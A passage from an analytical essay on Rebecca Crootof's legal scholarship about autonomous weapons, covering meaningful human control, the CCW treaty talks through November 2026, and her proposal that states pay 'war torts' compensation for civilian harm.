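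One of her own examples, landmines, weakens the argument. Campaigners claimed that landmines were already unlawful because they were indiscriminate by nature. The United States replied that its "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate. The general rule against indiscriminate weapons did not resolve the dispute, so the states that wanted to eliminate landmines had to write a specific treaty.

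### The floor, and a case where control costs lives

Crootof argues that, however "meaningful human control" is interpreted, it may add to the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions but never weaken them. The rule of feasible precautions requires attackers to take practicable steps to reduce harm to civilians. These three rules are the "floor" in her title.

Crootof gives the example of a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The robot arms committee's conditions for human control favor the bomber, because its crew can watch the target area and call off the attack, whereas many munitions cannot be recalled after launch. But the munition may be more accurate, which would let the commander use less explosive force and make the attack less likely to kill people nearby. It also keeps the attacking troops farther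 from danger. If a treaty made these conditions compulsory, the commander would have to choose the option that does more harm. Crootof expects some autonomous weapons to offer the same advantages as the munition, and she concludes that states should reject any definition of control that increases the risk to soldiers and civilians.

The case shows that more control does not always mean more protection. But her conclusion goes beyond the minimum standard she sets, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions protect civilians and do not guarantee the safety of the attacker's own troops. Many weapons treaties, including the one on landmines, require soldiers to accept some extra risk. Her argument is strong where a strict rule on control would lead to more civilian deaths, but much weaker where it would only deprive an army of an advantage.

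Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that only a ban on weapons without meaningful human control would guarantee such control. It also expected that requiring human control would solve the accountability problem, because someone would be in charge and therefore liable. Crootof replies that the person in charge would still have committed no war crime if a well-tested weapon did something unforeseen. She would make states liable in such cases.

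The prohibition and Crootof's floor also place the burden of proof on different sides. A prohibition requires an army to show that it has enough control before it may own the weapon, while the floor requires those who want stricter control to show that it would not lead to more deaths. Armies hold most of the evidence about how their weapons perform, which is a reason to put the burden on armies.

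In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), written with the law professors Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, Crootof considers decisions that people and algorithms make together, from drone strikes to cancer diagnosis. Lawmakers fall into what the article calls the "MABA-MABA trap" when they add a person to make up for something a machine does badly and assume that the strengths of both will simply combine. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination has failures of its own, such as a person who trusts the machine too much or has too little time to correct it.

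The article advises lawmakers to decide what purpose the person in the system serves, then regulate the whole system to support it. A person who is there to catch errors needs time, information and the power to stop the machine, while one who is there to protect the dignity of those affected may matter even without correcting anything. This improves on the 2016 paper, which treated control mainly as a way to reduce harm. By this standard, a treaty that merely requires "a human in the loop" seems inadequate, because an exhausted operator with three seconds to decide would satisfy it.

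### From expert meetings to a draft text

The parties to the CCW held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapons.

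In 2021 the ICRC recommended a two-tier treaty, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people. It would restrict all others by type of target, duration, area and scale of use, keep them away from civilians, and require human supervision. Human Rights Watch had proposed a similar structure the year before. These proposals brought ban advocates closer to Crootof, whose sample rules included limits on targets and places, although she presented such limits as options and they wanted to make them compulsory.

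The CCW moved slowly. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, complained that the 2021 review conference had agreed to further meetings without a specific goal. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called for a treaty by 2026, according to Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The CCW's parties instead told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. From 2024 the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for the text grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

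The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), in its December 18 version, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Like Crootof's definition, this one depends on what the system can do. A system still qualifies if a person has set its target parameters or if it only damages objects. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained in September 2026 that naming a class of targets does not exclude a weapon that picks individual targets within it. Harpy, which an operator sends to look for radars in general rather than a particular radar, would therefore meet the definition.

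The draft also replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Not everyone welcomed the change, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a September 2026 side event with the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the report contained a definition, a requirement of human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that each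 state should choose its own methods of control. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report incomplete but sufficient for negotiations to begin.

### The conference of November 2026

The review conference that would decide on such negotiations met in Geneva from November 16 to 21. About 100 of the CCW's 128 parties wanted a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* report. A proposal with a 2028 deadline had wider support.

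Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates met informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats cited in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument".

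Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
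| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The verb "elaborate" may matter less than the other changes. The UN General Assembly used it in a 2019 resolution that Russia sponsored, which led to a binding convention on cybercrime. Losing "protocol" and any reference to prohibitions did more damage, because the mandate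 no longer indicates what the instrument should contain or whether it should be binding.

A group of government experts must report back in 2028, but no treaty is due then and each party keeps its veto. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules must now look outside the CCW, which was Crootof's fallback in 2015. A separate treaty could avoid Russia's veto, but Russia would probably not join it.

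### How much she influenced the talks

The documented links between Crootof's work and the UN talks are limited. In her 2015 article, she thanks Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Paul Scharre for edits and contributions. Docherty was the lead researcher of *Losing Humanity*, and Scharre had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive. The acknowledgments show that Crootof was exchanging ideas with prominent people on both sides of the debate, but not that any government changed its position because of her.

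Several of her ideas resemble later developments, but others held them too. The GGE's definition, like hers, relies on capability, but its wording is closer to the ICRC's. In 2015 the ICRC described a weapon that can select and attack targets "without human intervention", and the Pentagon had used similar language in 2012. The GGE's definition also has nothing like her clause about conclusions drawn from gathered information. On at least one point, the campaigners probably influenced Crootof. Her test of whether an operator has "sufficient time" to judge a target closely follows the condition that the robot arms committee published in May 2014.

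Her claim that autonomous weapons already exist has become far more common. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written before the November conference, says they "are here – and spreading fast". But the ICRC said in 2016 that some weapons in use could already select and attack targets without human intervention, and the war in Ukraine has since given governments more direct evidence than a law review article could.

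The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, presented a field manual in March 2026 that works through realistic scenarios and the legal questions each raises. Crootof had recommended this kind of expert guidance, though the *Tallinn Manual* had provided a model before she wrote. The "framework protocol" of November 2026 resembles her preferred treaty design more closely. Løvold reports that nobody in Geneva seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is already a framework, and it disappeared from the text within hours.

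## War torts: making states pay for harm to civilians

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians by accident, Crootof would make the state that fielded it pay compensation. Her proposal answers Human Rights Watch's objection in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that nobody would be accountable for such deaths. A robot cannot form an intention, so it cannot commit a crime. Operators and programmers would be guilty only in the rare case where they meant the weapon to break the law. Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but here the subordinate is a robot and has not committed one.

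Human Rights Watch expects most victims who sue instead to fail, even in the United States, where the law is generally favorable to plaintiffs. The American military is immune from suits over its policy choices, wartime combat operations and acts in foreign countries. Its contractors are also immune if they built the weapon to government specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Even without these immunities, a victim would have to prove that extremely complex software was defective.

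Crootof replied in 2015 that a weapon can be lawful even if courts can punish nobody for its misuse, but that does not help the victims. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) gives a fuller answer. Crootof agrees with Human Rights Watch that nobody can be held criminally responsible for accidents caused by autonomous weapons, and adds that nobody should be.

### Why an accident is not a war crime

A programmer who designs an autonomous weapon to massacre villagers is a war criminal, and so is an officer who recklessly releases one in a city when it cannot tell civilians from fighters. Crootof's harder case is a naval weapon, programmed to torpedo enemy warships within a set area, that sinks a cruise ship although nobody intended this or acted recklessly. She thinks such accidents are inevitable because complex systems with closely interdependent parts eventually fail, even in industries as careful as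 nuclear power and spaceflight.

A war crime requires intent or recklessness, so negligence is not enough. A reckless person knows that something terrible may happen and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person fails to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken. The threshold is lower for commanders whose troops commit crimes, but the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia still required them to have information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". Crootof argues that knowing a weapon is generally unpredictable doesn't meet this test, just as knowing that human soldiers sometimes commit crimes doesn't.

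Several scholars wanted to change criminal law to cover these accidents. The military lawyer Geoffrey Corn, for example, would hold the officials who procure a weapon responsible for its foreseeable failures. Crootof thinks all such proposals amount to punishing negligence. Fatal mistakes are common in war, so nearly every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutors would either choose defendants for political reasons or bring no cases. States could not easily confine the rule to autonomous weapons, since other weapons can cause equally disastrous accidents. She also thinks it unjust to punish a person for a machine's unpredictable actions.

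Her argument is more convincing against criminalizing ordinary carelessness than against criminalizing gross negligence, because courts already apply roughly the latter standard to commanders who fail to control their troops. She notes that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes, but she offers no evidence that this has discredited their courts.

Tort law deals with civil wrongs, such as careless driving, for which an injured person can claim compensation. A court can order payment without finding anyone morally guilty. Crootof illustrates the difference with Henry Wirz, a Confederate officer hanged in 1865 for mistreating and killing Union prisoners. Wirz said that he was not to blame for the lack of food, clothing and shelter in his camp. If he was doing his best, she argues, the Confederacy should have paid reparations and Wirz should not have been a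 convict. If he enjoyed torturing prisoners, he deserved punishment, and the Confederacy could still have owed reparations for the conditions. (By the time of his trial the Confederacy had collapsed, so there was no state left to pay.)

### The 2016 proposal

In her 2016 article, Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of the law of armed conflict for which a state is responsible. The same act can also be a war crime. International law already requires states to make "full reparation" for their wrongful acts, so Crootof presents much of her proposal as a clarification of existing law. She wants a separate name because people now call every atrocity a war crime, which implies that someone must be guilty. She would hold the state liable rather than the operator or manufacturer because the state decides which weapons to buy and how to use them, and can afford to pay.

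For autonomous weapons this liability would be strict, so a state would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, victims would have to prove that someone was careless in making or using the weapon, which Crootof thinks would be nearly impossible. A negligence rule would also let a careful state escape liability even if it had no good reason to use the weapon. Strict liability would give states a reason to use such weapons less often as well as more carefully, and to protect them against hackers. A state could defend itself by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

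Crootof's definition of a war tort is in tension with her strict liability standard. A war tort must violate the law of armed conflict, but that law excuses reasonable mistakes. A state could therefore argue that an unforeseeable accident violated nothing. Crootof assumes that killing civilians in such an accident would still be a violation.

Victims would also need somewhere to bring their claims. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that consent, and in 2016 only 72 of the 193 members of the United Nations had given general consent to its jurisdiction. China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Crootof suggested that a protocol to her framework treaty might create a special tribunal, which states might accept more readily because it would hear only one kind of case. Independent officials, called "International Representative Plaintiffs",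 would sue on behalf of people who could not afford to sue or whose own government would not sue for them. The protocol could also require states to allow claims in their own courts.

### From autonomous weapons to all harm to civilians

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) attributes the accountability gap to the law of armed conflict itself, rather than to new technology as she had before. That law permits a great deal of harm to civilians. An army that bombs an ammunition depot and kills a family next door owes their relatives nothing if the harm it expected was not excessive. It usually owes nothing for a reasonable mistake either. Under the new proposal, states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict, whatever the weapon. Victims would therefore no longer have to show a violation, which was the difficulty with the 2016 version.

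Even victims of unlawful acts rarely receive money. *The Case for War Torts* (Crootof 2022) explains that states pay reparations to other states, which need not pass them on to victims. Governments also give up their citizens' claims in peace treaties. The International Criminal Court had by then ordered reparations in three cases, and it required individual payments to compensate for losses only in the case of Ahmad al-Mahdi. He could not afford them, so the court's trust fund, which relies largely on voluntary contributions, had to help.

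In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) compares the institutions that could handle claims: international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, domestic courts and hybrids. A tribunal could establish what happened and hold a particular state to account, while a commission that worked more like an insurer could pay people faster and require less proof. She had suggested in 2022 that one institution might offer both, so each victim could choose between a quick payment and a lawsuit.

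### Iran Air Flight 655 and the Minab school

On July 3, 1988, toward the end of the Iran–Iraq War, the USS *Vincennes* took fire from gunboats and pursued them into Iranian waters. Its Aegis system mislabeled an approaching airliner as an F-14 fighter. Other data suggested the plane was not a threat, but the crew authorized the system to fire. All 290 people on board died, 66 of them children. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. Crootof reports that in 1996 the two countries settled for $61.8 million in compensation to the victims' families. The United States never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone on the ship.

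The outcome would depend on which rules applied:

| Rules | What a prosecutor or claimant must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Someone meant to kill civilians or knowingly ran that risk | Probably no conviction, since the crew thought a fighter was attacking |
| State responsibility | The United States broke an international obligation | Iran has a claim, but the families do not; a reasonable mistake may be a defense |
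| War torts, 2016 | An autonomous weapon caused a serious violation | The United States pays without proof of carelessness, if the killing was a violation |
| War torts, 2022 | The attack harmed civilians in an armed conflict | The United States pays even if the mistake was reasonable and the attack lawful |

The last row assumes strict liability. The 2016 version fits this case awkwardly. Crootof classes Aegis as autonomous because of what it can do, so strict liability would apply even though people approved the shot. But she justified strict liability by arguing that a machine's independent choice breaks the link between a person's decision and the deaths, and on the *Vincennes* that link was intact. The 2022 version avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the type of weapon.

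In 2026, a strike during the US-Israeli war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its targeting software, Maven, was at fault. Maven is not an autonomous weapon in Crootof's sense, because it helps people choose targets but does not attack them itself. Under the 2022 version of war torts with strict liability, the state that carried out the strike would owe compensation whether or not the software was at fault. Under a negligence rule, the state's reliance on the software could still affect whether it was liable.

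### Would states agree to pay?

Crootof argued in 2016 that governments object to blame more than to payment. The United States offered compensation to the families of Flight 655 within days but rejected Iran's charge of a "massacre". It also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. She adds that the public will demand accountability after a disaster, so states that refuse tort liability may face broader criminal liability instead.

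These payments are weak evidence that states would accept a binding duty. A government that pays voluntarily decides whom to pay and how much, and war torts would take that choice away. Crootof acknowledges that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have come into force. It would be even harder to persuade states to accept the 2022 version, because it would cover ordinary bombs and shells as well as autonomous weapons.

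She hoped that Russia's invasion of Ukraine would change this. In November 2022, the UN General Assembly recommended a register of the damage, and Ukraine and other states were considering a claims commission. But the proposed commission would cover one war and be based on Russia's violations of international law, so it would not establish a duty to pay for lawful harm. States still have no general duty to pay for such harm. Hathaway and Squires (2026) write in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that in many cases states owe "nothing at all" to the innocent people they kill in war. The documented responses to war torts have come from other scholars, not from states or courts adopting the idea.

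### Is a new kind of liability needed?

One of those scholars, Abraham, proposes in *Frameworks for Accountability* to develop the existing law of state responsibility instead. Only states would have a right to reparations, and only for violations of the law of war. In February 2022, the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm to people, property and the environment, without requiring proof of every injury. Existing law can therefore produce large awards, though they go to a government. It cannot help people harmed by lawful attacks, a gap Crootof wants to close.

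Abraham thinks closing this gap would be a mistake. Crootof points out that domestic law makes people pay for harm caused by lawful activities, such as owning a dog or putting on a fireworks show. Abraham replies that the owner pays because the dog bit someone, which is a wrong, and that peacetime law forbids people to injure one another while the law of war often permits it. Crootof's rule would treat the same death as both permissible collateral damage and a wrong that requires reparation. The contradiction largely disappears if the payment spreads the costs of war without implying wrongdoing. Abraham comes close to accepting this when discussing Crootof's suggestion of a no-fault administrative scheme alongside a fault-based one. The no-fault scheme would resemble insurance more than tort law.

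A rich state might also treat civilian deaths as an expense, and Crootof notes that tort liability can seem to "license" harmful acts. She would keep the law of war crimes in force alongside war torts, so no state could buy the right to target civilians. The objection is weak for lawful attacks, because armies can already carry them out without owing the victims anything. It is harder to predict how war torts would affect armies' conduct. Crootof expects a central record of claims to help armies learn from their mistakes, but an army might also conceal deaths to avoid paying. In the 2009 article *Avoid or compensate?*, Ronen warned that a rule close to strict liability would probably upset the balance of interests in the laws of armed conflict.

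Human Rights Watch raises a different objection, that "No-fault compensation is not the same as accountability". It argues that victims are entitled to see the guilty punished, and that payment would not deter future harm or deliver retribution. Crootof agrees that money cannot replace punishment, but in her hard case nobody deserves to be punished. A ban advocate can answer that states should not use weapons that kill without anyone being guilty. But human control does not guarantee punishment either. The ship's crew approved the shot that brought down Flight 655, and the Navy punished nobody.

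Administrative accountability, which Dickinson (2018) recommends in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is another option besides criminal punishment and compensation. Under this approach, militaries and other government bodies investigate incidents, discipline individuals and change their procedures. This does not require criminal intent, so it could address carelessness that a war crimes court could not. But it depends on officials being willing to investigate their own institutions, and an internal inquiry does not by itself compensate the victims.
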